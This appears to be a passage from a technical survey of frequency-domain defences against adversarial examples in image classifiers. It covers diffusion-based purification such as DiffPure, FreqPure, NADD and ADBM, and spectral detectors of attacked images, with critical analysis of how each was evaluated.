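At 8/255, random deletion raised the PSNR of the baseline network from 19.0 to 24.0 decibels, compared with 21.8 for a fixed mask. Adversarial training alone gave 22.1, and the complete system gave 26.9. Yue and colleagues do not describe averaging over the random masks during the attack, so an attacker using EOT might do better. An attacker could also try to fool the detector so that the high frequencies stay in place.

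How a network enlarges its internal features also affects its robustness. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked two deblurring networks, Restormer and NAFNet, and found repeating peaks in the spectra of the outputs. The patterns were hard to see in images restored without an attack but obvious under attack. Because longer filters come closer to ideal interpolation, the researchers replaced pixel shuffle with transposed convolutions 11 pixels wide, alongside smaller ones for local detail.

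This raised NAFNet's PSNR after ten steps of PGD at about 8/255 from 8.7 to 11.4 decibels, but lowered its PSNR on clean images from 32.9 to 30.8. Restormer's PSNR under attack rose from 9.0 to 12.8. The attacked networks' outputs had fewer periodic artefacts, but they were still about as inaccurate as a uniformly grey picture, which would score about 11 decibels against a photograph with the contrast of the earlier model image.

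## Removal by diffusion models

A diffusion purifier adds random noise to the attacked image until the noise is much stronger than the perturbation. A diffusion model then removes the noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it. Most work on this approach builds on DiffPure, a 2022 defence that uses ready-made diffusion models and leaves the classifier unchanged.

### Adding noise and taking it away

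The first stage mixes the image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ has an independent standard normal value for every pixel and colour, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the image's power that remains at step $t$. A typical diffusion model has 1,000 steps, and almost nothing of the image is left after the last one. DiffPure stops at step 100 for CIFAR-10, because more noise would also destroy the object the classifier has to recognise.

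In the second stage, a network $Z$ estimates the noise in $x_t$, which gives an estimate of the clean image:

$$x_{0|t}=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,Z(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The purifier moves part of the way from $x_t$ towards this estimate and repeats this until it reaches step 0. DDPM, a common sampler, adds a little fresh noise at each step. DDIM, another common sampler, adds no noise during these steps, so its only randomness comes from the first stage.

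The original argument for DiffPure is that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike, so a model trained to remove noise from clean images should also work on attacked ones. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that this does not guarantee that the output will belong to the right class. If the noise hides too much of the image, the model may turn a cat into a convincing dog.

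The step-by-step repair may matter less than the added noise. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10, varying its number of reverse steps. With the DDIM sampler, robust accuracy was 41.2% for 100 steps and 41.4% for a single step, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 93.5% to 91.8%. A single step gives roughly the average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy input, which is blurry wherever the noise has hidden detail. The protection therefore does not seem to require the model to generate sharp new texture.

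### Which frequencies the noise hides

The added noise has a flat spectrum, while a photograph's amplitude falls as $1/f$, so the noise overwhelms the finest waves first. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, which doubles all amplitudes, so the $2/f$ model image used earlier becomes $4/f$ and an attack of 8/255 becomes 16/255.

Suppose the noising stage keeps 90% of the signal power, which is about what DiffPure keeps on CIFAR-10 with the usual noise schedule. The image's amplitude is then $\sqrt{0.9}\times4/f\approx3.79/f$, and the noise has a typical amplitude of $\sqrt{0.1}\approx0.316$ at every frequency. The two are equal at

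$$f=\frac{3.79}{0.316}=12$$

out of 16 cycles. A flat attack of 8/255 keeps an amplitude of $\sqrt{0.9}\times16/255\approx0.060$. The noise exceeds it by a factor of 5.3 in amplitude, or about 28 in power, at all frequencies alike.

| Cycles per image | Image amplitude | Noise amplitude | Attack amplitude | Gain of the best linear denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.79 | 0.316 | 0.060 | 99% |
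| 2 | 1.90 | 0.316 | 0.060 | 97% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.316 | 0.060 | 90% |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.316 | 0.060 | 69% |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.316 | 0.060 | 36% |

The last column gives the Wiener gain for recovering the image from the added noise. That fraction of the attack's amplitude would also remain after denoising, because the denoiser applies the same gain to the attack as to the image. Over the 32 × 32 grid, about 30% of a flat attack's energy would remain. A Wiener filter tuned to the attack alone left 92%, so the added noise helps by making a much stronger filter the best choice. But an attack confined to one or two cycles would remain almost unchanged, however weak it is relative to the noise.

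Unlike a linear filter, a diffusion model can use edges, textures and the shapes of familiar objects to separate image from noise. The table is therefore a rough guide to which frequencies the input still determines and does not predict the output.

### Far from the original, but close together

Liu and Wei's CIFAR-10 measurements fit the two-part error identity. The total error, which is the L2 distance to the clean image, grew from 1.08 to 3.64, while the radius of a neighbourhood of inputs shrank from 1.00 to 0.24 with the noise held fixed.

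Uniform random noise of up to 8/255 produces a radius of 1.00 on a CIFAR-10 image. The second measurement therefore applies to a perturbation with a flat spectrum and can be compared with the linear estimate. The diffusion model left 24% of the amplitude, or about 6% of the energy, against 30% for the linear denoiser.

If an attack shrank by the same factor, its norm would fall from 1.08 to about 0.26. The square of that norm would be 0.5% of the squared total error. Nearly all the rest would be restoration distortion, in which the model replaces the picture's details with others.

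Changing the sampler mostly changes the distortion. With DDIM, the final distance was 2.81 instead of 3.64, and the structural similarity to the clean image (1 for identical images) was 0.87 instead of 0.80. Before purification, the similarity was about 0.96. People who compare purified images with the originals may therefore be judging the distortion and learning very little about the attack.

Liu and Wei also compared the directions in which purification moved an image. The correlation between directions was 0.22 for two different draws of the noise and 0.93 for two nearby inputs with the same noise. The random noise contributed about 170 times as much variance to the output as the small differences between inputs did.

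They found that the amount of compression with fixed noise predicts how robust the purified system is, while the distance between the distributions of purified and clean images does not, even though purification reduced that distance. According to their analysis, diffusion models mainly compress changes that lead away from the set of natural images and largely preserve changes within it. A gentle shift in lighting, for example, is a natural change that is also low-frequency. This agrees with the table, where an attack made of the coarsest waves is the hardest to remove.

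### How robust is DiffPure?

Estimates of DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 have fallen sharply since 2022, although the defence has not changed. Liu and Wei collect four of these estimates.

The original DiffPure paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its evaluation computed gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards through the process instead of storing every step. In practice the numerical solver makes errors, so the attack follows a slightly wrong gradient.

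Lee and Kim reported 46.84% in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023). They used PGD with EOT and a surrogate process. The surrogate removes the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps so that the attacker can differentiate through it directly.

In *ADBM*, Li and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 45.83% using exact gradients through all 100 denoising steps. They recomputed intermediate results when needed instead of keeping them in memory. Their attack takes 200 steps with 20 noise draws each, or 4,000 gradients per image. Doubling the number of attack steps or draws changed the result by less than half a percentage point. Under BPDA, the same defence appeared to have a robust accuracy of 81.4%.

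The last estimate, 16.8%, comes from an evaluation by a different Liu and colleagues where the attacker knows the random noise the purifier will use.

The second and third figures probably belong to different classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues list Lee and Kim's 46.84% under WRN-28-10 and give 51.13% for the larger WRN-70-16. Li and colleagues compare their own result with 51.13%, and their other DiffPure figures match those they report for WRN-70-16. Exact gradients therefore seem to have lowered the estimate by about five points rather than one.

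The 16.8% estimate assumes an attacker who knows the noise, but a defender can draw fresh noise for each image and keep it secret. The attacker then has to find one perturbation that works for most draws, which is harder even with perfect gradients. Liu and Wei nevertheless attribute the difference between the last two estimates mainly to a failure of the attack, because averaging over draws with EOT does not recover the best direction for any particular draw. On this view, 16.8% measures how well purification removes the perturbation, while 45.83% also includes the benefit of hiding the noise from the attacker. This benefit shrinks if the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs to succeed only once.

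### FreqPure

Pei and colleagues designed FreqPure to reduce the distortion that restoration introduces. The low-frequency components of an attacked image are relatively close to those of the original, so FreqPure keeps them and uses the diffusion model to regenerate the rest.

1. Add noise to the attacked image up to a chosen step.
2. Estimate the clean image $x_{0|t}$ from the noisy one.
3. Take the Fourier transforms of this estimate and of the attacked image, and split both into amplitudes and phases.
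4. Replace the estimate's low-frequency amplitudes with those of the attacked image.
5. Clip the estimate's low-frequency phases so that they stay within a distance $\delta$ of the attacked image's phases.
6. Transform back, use the corrected estimate to draw the next, slightly less noisy image, and return to step 2.

In symbols, with $A$ for amplitude and $\phi$ for phase, the corrections in steps 4 and 5 are

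$$A\leftarrow A_{\mathrm{adv}}\ \text{ for } f<D_A,\qquad \phi\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(\phi,\ \phi_{\mathrm{adv}}-\delta,\ \phi_{\mathrm{adv}}+\delta\big)\ \text{ for } f<D_P$$

The published pseudocode starts from pure noise instead of the noised attacked image. This must be a mistake, since the paper's text describes step 1 as above.

Pei and colleagues treat the phase more cautiously because they found that attacks disturb it at all frequencies. They clip the phase instead of copying it, so the diffusion model can correct small errors that copying would preserve.

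The best settings on CIFAR-10 were $D_A=3$, $D_P=2$ and $\delta=0.2$ radians, or about 11°. The cut-offs $D_A$ and $D_P$ are very low, since only 25 of the 1,024 frequencies in each colour channel lie within a distance of 3 from zero, and only 9 within 2. Those 25 frequencies hold about 44% of the model image's energy, excluding average brightness, but only 2.4% of a flat attack's energy.

### Two theorems about the noised image

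Pei and colleagues support the design with two formulas for the damage done by noise. The first gives the variance of the change in amplitude at one frequency:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta A_t)\approx\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{2}-\frac{(1-\bar\alpha_t)^2}{16\,|\hat x_0|^2\,\bar\alpha_t}$$

This formula is the corrected version from the paper's appendix, since the main text omits the square on $|\hat x_0|$. The first term is the same for every frequency, so where the image is much stronger than the noise, the noise shifts all amplitudes by about the same absolute amount. In the worked example, the typical shift is 0.22, which is 6% of the remaining amplitude at 1 cycle and 47% at 8 cycles.

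The derivation assumes that the image is far stronger than the noise. Once the noise has more than eight times the image's power, the formula gives an impossible negative variance. The true variance does keep growing with $t$, as claimed, but the derivation supports this only within a limited range.

The second formula, $1/\sqrt{1-K^2}-1$, gives the variance of the phase error. It is the same expression as in the earlier discussion of phase errors, but $K$ is now the ratio of the noise to what remains of the image at one frequency. It holds only when the signal-to-noise ratio, $1/K$, is above 1. In the worked example, the typical ratio drops below 1 beyond 12 cycles, where more than half of the grid's frequencies lie. Even at 8 cycles, where the image is 1.5 times as strong as typical noise, about one noise draw in ten is stronger than the image.

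A more important limitation is that both theorems describe the image after noising, before the diffusion model repairs it. At one cycle, the image is still 12 times as strong as the noise, so even a linear denoiser would recover it almost perfectly. The theorems therefore don't establish Pei and colleagues' conclusion that existing purifiers damage images excessively. Showing this would require measuring the restoration distortion of the final output at each frequency.

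One test compared purified clean images with the originals using features from DINO, a network trained without labels. The average similarity was 0.917 for FreqPure and 0.887 for DiffPure. These images contained no attack, so the comparison measures only the distortion caused by restoration. It supports the claim that FreqPure reduces this distortion, but does not show which frequencies account for the improvement.

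### FreqPure's results

Pei and colleagues tested FreqPure with a WRN-28-10 on 512 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 92.19% on clean images. Accuracy on attacked images depended heavily on the attack, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Attack | FreqPure | Adversarially trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with EOT | 59.39% | 65–66% |
| AutoAttack | 77.35% | 61–63% |
| BPDA with EOT | 89.07% | not reported |

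AutoAttack was slightly stronger than PGD against the adversarially trained classifiers, as expected, but 18 points weaker against FreqPure. AutoAttack adjusts its own step sizes, which works well when the same input always gives the same loss, but FreqPure's loss changes with every noise draw. Li and colleagues also found PGD with EOT more effective than AutoAttack with EOT against diffusion purifiers.

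BPDA failed for another reason. Its simplest form ignores the purifier when computing gradients, but in Liu and Wei's tests the purified image was more than three times as far from the clean image as the attacked input was.

Only the lowest figure, 59.39%, is a good measure of robustness, and by that measure adversarial training did better. It also did better for WRN-70-16, where FreqPure reached 62.50% under PGD and the adversarially trained classifiers reached 69% to 70%. Under an L2 limit of 0.5, FreqPure did better for WRN-28-10, with 87.89% compared with at most 86.14% for adversarial training.

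Even 59.39% may be too high, because the attack used Lee and Kim's surrogate process. Attacking with exact gradients later lowered DiffPure's accuracy by about five points. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that such defences are hard to evaluate because their gradients are difficult to compute.

Their comparison with DiffPure contains an apparent printing error in the other direction. They give DiffPure's accuracy under PGD as 56.84%, whereas Nguyen and colleagues give 46.84%, with the same margin for clean images. With 46.84%, FreqPure's improvement over DiffPure would be more than 12 points instead of less than three.

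The ablation removes one or both of the frequency corrections.

| Amplitudes copied | Phases clipped | Clean images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 91.79% | 71.68% |
| Yes | No | 89.07% | 77.35% |
| No | Yes | 91.41% | 76.17% |
| Yes | Yes | 92.19% | 77.35% |

Each correction raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about five points, but adding the second raised it only from 76.17% to 77.35%, a difference of six images. Copying the amplitudes alone also lowered accuracy on clean images, even though this step is meant to preserve content. Combining amplitudes from one picture with phases from another may distort both.

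The larger problem is that the ablation uses AutoAttack, which is known to perform poorly against this defence. A better result could therefore mean that the change removes more of the perturbation, or only that it makes AutoAttack less effective. Repeating the ablation with PGD would be more informative.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, FreqPure reached 71.88% accuracy on clean images and 59.77% under PGD at 4/255. The attack ran for only 20 steps, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10.

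### What the retained frequencies give an attacker

An attacker can get changes through FreqPure by making them in the low-frequency amplitudes. At the last step, FreqPure outputs the corrected estimate, so apart from clipping at black and white, the output has exactly the attacked image's 25 low-frequency amplitudes. Random noise does not affect how these amplitudes pass through, so they give the attacker a more reliable gradient than the rest of the system does.

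Pei and colleagues justify the copying by observing that attacks hardly change low-frequency amplitudes. That was true of the attacks they measured, which weren't designed to target those frequencies, but an attacker who knows about FreqPure could target them. A single wave that changes pixel values by at most 8/255 can alter the model image's amplitude at one cycle by 25%, while an attack of the same size with a flat spectrum has only 1.6% of the image's amplitude there.

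How many errors this would cause depends on the classifier. Yin and colleagues found standard CIFAR-10 classifiers fairly robust at the very lowest frequencies, so perturbations there may be of limited use on that dataset. ImageNet classifiers are more vulnerable to coarse perturbations. PGD through the whole defence can in principle find these perturbations, but Sharma and colleagues found that unrestricted attacks missed low-frequency solutions that a band-limited attack found. The direct test would be to attack FreqPure using only the frequencies it copies, but Pei and colleagues do not report one.

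Steering towards the attacked image, as FreqPure does, may bring back some of the attack. An earlier method guides every denoising step towards the input. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, this guidance raised accuracy on clean images from 92.5% to 93.2% but cut robust accuracy from 42.2% to 22.1%. However, it acts on all frequencies, so it returns far more of the attack than FreqPure's 25 amplitudes would.

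### More noise with a temporary pull towards the input

NADD, Nguyen and colleagues' defence, also uses the attacked image as a guide but stops before the end, so it can start with much more noise. Its diffusion model adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ without shrinking the image. On that scale, keeping 90% of the signal power corresponds to $\sigma=1/3$, whereas NADD worked best at $\sigma=16$. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise at $\sigma=16$ is four times as strong as the model image even at one cycle, so little of the picture remains except its average brightness.

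The content comes back through what Nguyen and colleagues call the ring proximity correction. They choose a target $\bar x_0$, which is the attacked image plus a random offset whose length lies between two limits. At each reverse step they mix the target into the result. Their update simplifies to

$$\hat x_{t_i}=(1-w_i)\times(\text{ordinary denoising step})+w_i\,\bar x_0$$

The weight $w_i$ falls as the noise level falls and is zero below a cut-off, where the diffusion model works without guidance. The cut-off was 0.585 in most of the CIFAR-10 experiments. At this noise level, the noise and the model image are equally strong at about 7 cycles, compared with 12 for DiffPure. The real boundary is probably at a higher frequency, because mixing in the target also removes some of the noise.

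The ablation varied this cut-off. When the correction continued to the end, robust accuracy under PGD fell close to zero, because the model rebuilt the perturbation along with the image. Stopping at a noise level between 0.4 and 0.6 greatly improved robust accuracy. Stopping earlier, at a higher noise level, lowered accuracy on clean images.

The random offset, which is meant to keep the output from landing too close to the attacked image, is a less convincing part of the explanation. A random direction among 3,072 pixel values is almost perpendicular to the attack, so an offset of length 0.5 or 1 can cancel very little of it. Larger offsets did improve robust accuracy up to a point, perhaps because they made the defence less predictable.

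The accompanying theorem gives little support either. With 38 steps, the inner radius it guarantees is at most 0.005, and the guaranteed probability that the image lies outside that radius is only about 0.5%. The theorem also describes the image when the correction stops, not the final output.

With a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, NADD's accuracy was 90.22% on clean images, 59.52% under PGD with EOT and 71.09% under AutoAttack. The PGD figure is almost the same as FreqPure's but is more reliable, because NADD uses so few steps that Nguyen and colleagues could compute full gradients. Purifying an ImageNet image took 1.08 seconds on one GPU, compared with 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's defence, which purifies each image eight times.

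On ImageNet, they report a record robust accuracy of 44.23% under AutoAttack at 4/255 with a ResNet-50. AutoAttack overstated NADD's robustness on CIFAR-10 by almost 12 points, so a PGD test on ImageNet might well give a lower number. They leave attacks tailored to the correction for future work.

### Can the noise target particular frequencies?

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MANI-Pure*, change the noise instead of the denoising, and combine the result with FreqPure. They argue that flat noise harms the coarse content unnecessarily, while attacks mainly affect frequencies where the image is weak. Their method divides the attacked image's spectrum into bands, computes the average amplitude $M_i$ in each, and assigns the band a weight of

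$$w_i=\frac{1}{M_i^{\gamma}+\epsilon_0}$$

where $\gamma$ controls how strongly weak bands stand out and $\epsilon_0$ prevents division by zero. An inverse Fourier transform turns the weights into a map $W$ with one value per pixel. The method multiplies ordinary Gaussian noise by this map, pixel by pixel.

That last step undoes the purpose. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and $W$ only changes its strength in different places, its expected power at every frequency is

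$$\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m,n}W[m,n]^2$$

which does not depend on the frequency. The noise still has a flat spectrum. To concentrate it in weak bands, one would have to multiply its Fourier coefficients by the weights and then transform back. Either the code of Huang and colleagues differs from the published formula, or any benefit comes from where in the picture the noise falls.

Their results are inconclusive. With CLIP as the classifier, they report 94.14% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 91.02% under PGD with EOT at 8/255, compared with 91.77% and 90.17% for FreqPure alone. But they ran PGD for only 10 steps with 10 noise draws per step, or 100 gradients per image, while Li and colleagues used 4,000. DiffPure scored 85.55% in the same test, less than one point below its accuracy on clean images.

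An attack that weak hardly tests robustness, so the ranking of the purifiers mostly reflects how well CLIP recognises their output. By that standard, MANI-Pure seems to cause less harmful distortion. A stronger attack is needed to test the claim that it surpasses the best defences on RobustBench.

### Attacks on amplitude and phase

Most tests of diffusion purifiers use attacks that change pixel values. In *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) also attacked ImageNet images by multiplying the amplitudes of their frequency components, shifting the phases, and combining these changes. They then purified the images as DiffPure does. The table gives averages over three sets of 512 images.

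| Classifier | Images | Pixel attack | Amplitude attack | Phase attack | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Unpurified | 1.2% | 13.0% | 12.7% | 76.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Purified | 64.3% | 67.1% | 67.0% | 70.1% |
| ViT-B-16 | Unpurified | 0.2% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 80.5% |
| ViT-B-16 | Purified | 74.5% | 74.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Swin-B | Unpurified | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 84.6% |
| Swin-B | Purified | 77.3% | 77.3% | 77.4% | 78.8% |

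The two transformers, ViT-B-16 and Swin-B, classified purified attacked images almost as accurately as purified clean ones, so most of their remaining accuracy loss came from distortion introduced by restoration. For the ResNet-50, the perturbation that survived purification still lowered accuracy by three to six points.

This is the opposite of what the linear estimate suggests. The perturbations for the ResNet-50 were mainly high-frequency, while those for the transformers were at middle and low frequencies, where noise should hide them less. More noise did not help Swin-B either. In a smaller test, its average accuracy on purified attacked images was 79.4% with the least noise and 78.7% with somewhat more.

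The type of attack is a likely reason, because it penalises large changes heavily and so, like C&W, tends to produce perturbations that almost any disturbance can undo. The attacks also appear to target only the classifier, although the setup description mentions gradients through the purifier.

Amerehi and Healy report that purification beat adversarial training on these attacks, averaging 66.2% against 39.5% for the ResNet-50. If the attacks ignored the purifier, the comparison is uneven, because attacks on the adversarially trained classifier targeted the complete system. The experiment is good evidence that diffusion can undo unfamiliar kinds of perturbation in a grey-box setting, but it does not show that diffusion withstands an adaptive attack on amplitude or phase.

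### Training the denoiser on attacked images

DiffPure's diffusion model is trained without attacked images, so it does not learn to remove attacks specifically. In the worked example, the noise has 28 times the attack's power, but the attack remains in the noisy image. More noise would cover the attack better but destroy more of the picture. Li and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off with their adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM), which learns to turn noised attacked images into clean ones.

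During training, the network receives

$$\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\big(x_0+s_t\,\epsilon_a\big)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad s_t=\frac{1/\bar\alpha_t-1}{1/\bar\alpha_T-1}$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon_a$ is an adversarial perturbation and $T$ is the step at which purification starts. At $t=T$ the factor $s_t$ is 1, so the perturbation is as strong as in a real noised attacked image. At $t=0$ it is zero. The network thus learns to remove the perturbation gradually, together with the noise.

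Li and colleagues compute the perturbations with three steps of PGD through the denoiser and the classifier. They choose $t$ and the noise once per training step and keep them fixed during the attack, to avoid averaging over many noise draws. Letting the noise vary during the attack, or leaving the classifier out of it, removed about three quarters of the improvement over DiffPure, averaged over three kinds of test attack. Training starts from a pretrained diffusion model and takes about a tenth as many steps as that model's original training.

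The table compares ADBM with DiffPure and with the adversarially trained classifier that performed best in the L-infinity test. All results are for CIFAR-10 with a WRN-70-16. An L1 limit restricts the sum of the absolute changes.

| Defence | Clean images | L-infinity, 8/255 | L1, 12 | L2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
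| Adversarial training | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |

Adversarial training was far better against L-infinity attacks, the kind used in its training, and far worse against L1 and L2 attacks. ADBM was also trained only on L-infinity attacks, but its gain over DiffPure carried over to L1 attacks and, to a smaller degree, to L2 attacks. It also worked with other classifiers without further training.

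Li and colleagues prove that ADBM would remove the perturbation perfectly if its training loss fell to zero. The loss cannot reach zero in practice, because the network would have to recover every detail of the original from an image whose highest frequencies are masked by the added noise. The measured gain of about five points under L-infinity attacks is a better indication of what the extra training achieves.

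## Detecting attacked images from their spectra

A defender who cannot remove a perturbation can still try to recognise attacked images and refuse to classify them. A spectral detector uses a second classifier to label an image as clean or attacked based on its spectrum.

### Training on amplitudes and phases

Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *SpectralDefense*, attacked CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images that a VGG-16 network had classified correctly. They kept each successful attack together with its clean original, which gave about 8,000 pairs for CIFAR-10, and set aside 20% of the pairs for testing. Their simplest detector takes the Fourier transform of each colour channel and passes the 3,072 amplitudes to logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum:

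$$s(x)=b+\sum_{c,k,l}w_c[k,l]\,|\hat x_c[k,l]|$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and the detector flags an image if $s(x)$ is positive. A second version uses phases instead of amplitudes. Two more detectors do the same with feature maps, the grids of numbers that the classifier's internal layers compute from the image.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10. FGSM, BIM and PGD used a perturbation limit of 0.03, just under 8/255. The false-alarm rates are derived from the paper's reported precision and recall.

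| Attack | Attacked images detected (image amplitudes) | Clean images flagged (image amplitudes) | Accuracy (feature-map phases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.5% | 2% | 97.0% |
| BIM | 93.5% | 6% | 98.0% |
| PGD | 93.3% | 6% | 96.9% |
| DeepFool | 53.2% | 40% | 86.1% |
| C&W | 51.0% | 42% | 86.8% |

DeepFool and C&W perturbations are so small that they barely alter the image's spectrum. They still have to change the classifier's internal values, so feature maps help detect them.

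The feature-map results may be too favourable, because Harder and colleagues left out clean images that the classifier got wrong. Many clean images that confuse the classifier lie close to the boundary between two classes, as DeepFool images do, so they could cause extra false alarms in practice.

The phases of the image itself were almost useless for detection, with rates of 51% to 53%. A flat perturbation of 8/255 typically shifts the phases of the $2/f$ model image by 10° at 16 cycles. But the phases of clean photographs already take every value from 0° to 360°, and small random shifts leave that spread unchanged.

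Harder and colleagues also trained detectors on parts of the amplitude spectrum. For BIM, the AUC (the probability that a detector scores a random attacked image higher than a random clean one) was 54% with frequencies numbered 0 to 8, about 98% with 8 to 16 or 16 to 24, and 59% with 24 to 32. They concluded that attacks are "a mid-frequency issue".

The numbering makes this doubtful. On a 32-pixel grid, counts above 16 cycles only repeat lower frequencies. If the ranges follow the usual DFT order, as the paper's formula suggests, both outer ranges contain low frequencies and both middle ranges contain high ones. That would explain why the results come in matching pairs, and it would mean the detector relied on fine detail. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* cites *SpectralDefense* for the claim that C&W perturbations are mainly mid-frequency, but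 the band test covered only BIM and DeepFool.

### Smaller perturbations are harder to detect

Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, tested the method on AutoAttack with two wide residual networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. They report the share of attacks missed and the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms. If the test set contains equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a detector that catches a share $r$ of the attacks has a false-alarm rate of

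$$f=\frac{2r}{F_1}-r-1$$

The table applies this formula to the detector that uses only image amplitudes.

| Limit | CIFAR-10: attack success | Detected | False alarms | ImageNet: attack success | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 4% | 100% | 99% | 29% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 91% | 45% |
| 2/255 | 93% | 95% | 28% | 100% | 72% | 67% |
| 1/255 | 50% | 77% | 41% | 100% | 56% | 55% |
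| 0.5/255 | 12% | 53% | 41% | 97% | 58% | 55% |

The paper's abstract gives a "detection accuracy" of 99.3% for ImageNet at 8/255. That figure counts only the attacked images, and the same detector flagged more than a quarter of the clean ones. In the same setting, a detector using feature maps caught 98.7% of attacks and flagged about 5% of clean images. At 1/255, even the feature-map detector caught only 69% of attacks and flagged about 35% of clean images.

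Detection worsens quickly as the perturbation shrinks because the power it adds depends on the square of its amplitude. A perturbation with $K$ times the image's amplitude and an unrelated phase raises the average power by a fraction $K^2$. In the model image, a flat perturbation of 8/255 raises the power at 16 cycles by about 6%. At 1/255, $K$ is an eighth as large and the increase is only 0.1%, far less than the variation between photographs. On ImageNet, an attack with the smaller perturbation is still almost as effective.

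Detecting AutoAttack mostly means detecting PGD. AutoAttack's standard mode runs four attacks in turn, starting with a version of PGD, and gives each one only the images on which the previous attacks failed. Against an undefended classifier, the first attack leaves few images for the others. When Lorenz and colleagues ran the four separately on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the F1 scores were 94% and 91% for the two versions of PGD, but 60% for FAB and 64% for Square Attack, both below the 67% that a detector would score by flagging every image.

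*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2021), a second follow-up, added CIFAR-100, photographs of faces, and image widths of 32, 64 and 128 pixels. At the usual perturbation limits, FGSM, BIM, PGD and AutoAttack became easier to detect as the images grew. Detection of DeepFool and C&W stayed close to chance, even with feature maps. Harder and colleagues had reached 84% to 87% accuracy on these two attacks, using feature-map phases for CIFAR-10 and feature-map amplitudes for CIFAR-100. The follow-up used only amplitudes, but this cannot explain the drop on CIFAR-100, where Harder and colleagues also used amplitudes. The follow-up also attacked a different kind of network, which may have contributed to the drop.

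Lorenz and colleagues argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 is "unrealistically strong" and therefore a poor benchmark. They measure an attack's practical success as its success rate times the share of attacks that the detector misses. This measure ignores false alarms, so a detector that flagged every image would look perfect. One of their detectors for DeepFool missed only 0.3% of the attacks but also flagged about 99.7% of clean images, and they left the measure blank in that case. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) repeats the criticism of AutoAttack but still calls it an important benchmark.

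### False alarms when attacks are rare

Half of the images in these tests were attacked. In most real uses the share would be much smaller, so a larger proportion of alarms would be false.

Suppose one image in 1,000 is attacked, and a detector catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of clean images. Out of 100,000 images, 100 are attacked and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean images. Of the 1,098 alarms,

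$$\frac{99}{99+999}\approx 9\%$$

are true. With the false-alarm rates calculated above for AutoAttack at 8/255, about 3% of the alarms would be true on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on ImageNet.

The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be true. The tests by Lorenz and colleagues are too small to establish a rate that low. They used about 300 clean images per setting, and a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would have a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

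### What the detector learns to recognise

A detector trained on examples learns how the attacked images in its training set differ from the clean ones. Harder and colleagues tested whether detectors transfer by training them on one attack and testing them on another. The detector using image amplitudes had an AUC of at least 97% for every combination of FGSM, BIM and PGD. This was an easy test because all three attacks take steps based on the gradient's sign and had the same perturbation limit. The detector using feature-map phases transferred well between C&W and DeepFool, with an AUC of about 90%. The detector using feature-map amplitudes had an AUC of 33% on DeepFool after training on C&W, so it tended to rate clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones. Harder and colleagues did not test transfer from the sign-based attacks to DeepFool or C&W.

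Shah, Khakhi and colleagues (2021) report a similar divide in *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples*. Their detector, which uses amplitude, phase and image entropy, was 99% accurate for FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10 but 50% accurate for DeepFool and C&W on ImageNet.

Recent detectors are based on opposite assumptions about how attacks change an image's high frequencies. *FeatureLens* (2025) combines 51 measurements of an image, nine of them from its Fourier spectrum, on the grounds that attacks tend to amplify high frequencies. *DE-FIVE* (2026), a detector for images designed to manipulate a model that accepts image prompts, cites earlier work in which attacked images had markedly weaker high frequencies. It uses the ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency energy and a measure of how evenly the energy is spread. Both assumptions can be correct for particular attacks,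 since the spectrum depends on the attack and the classifier.

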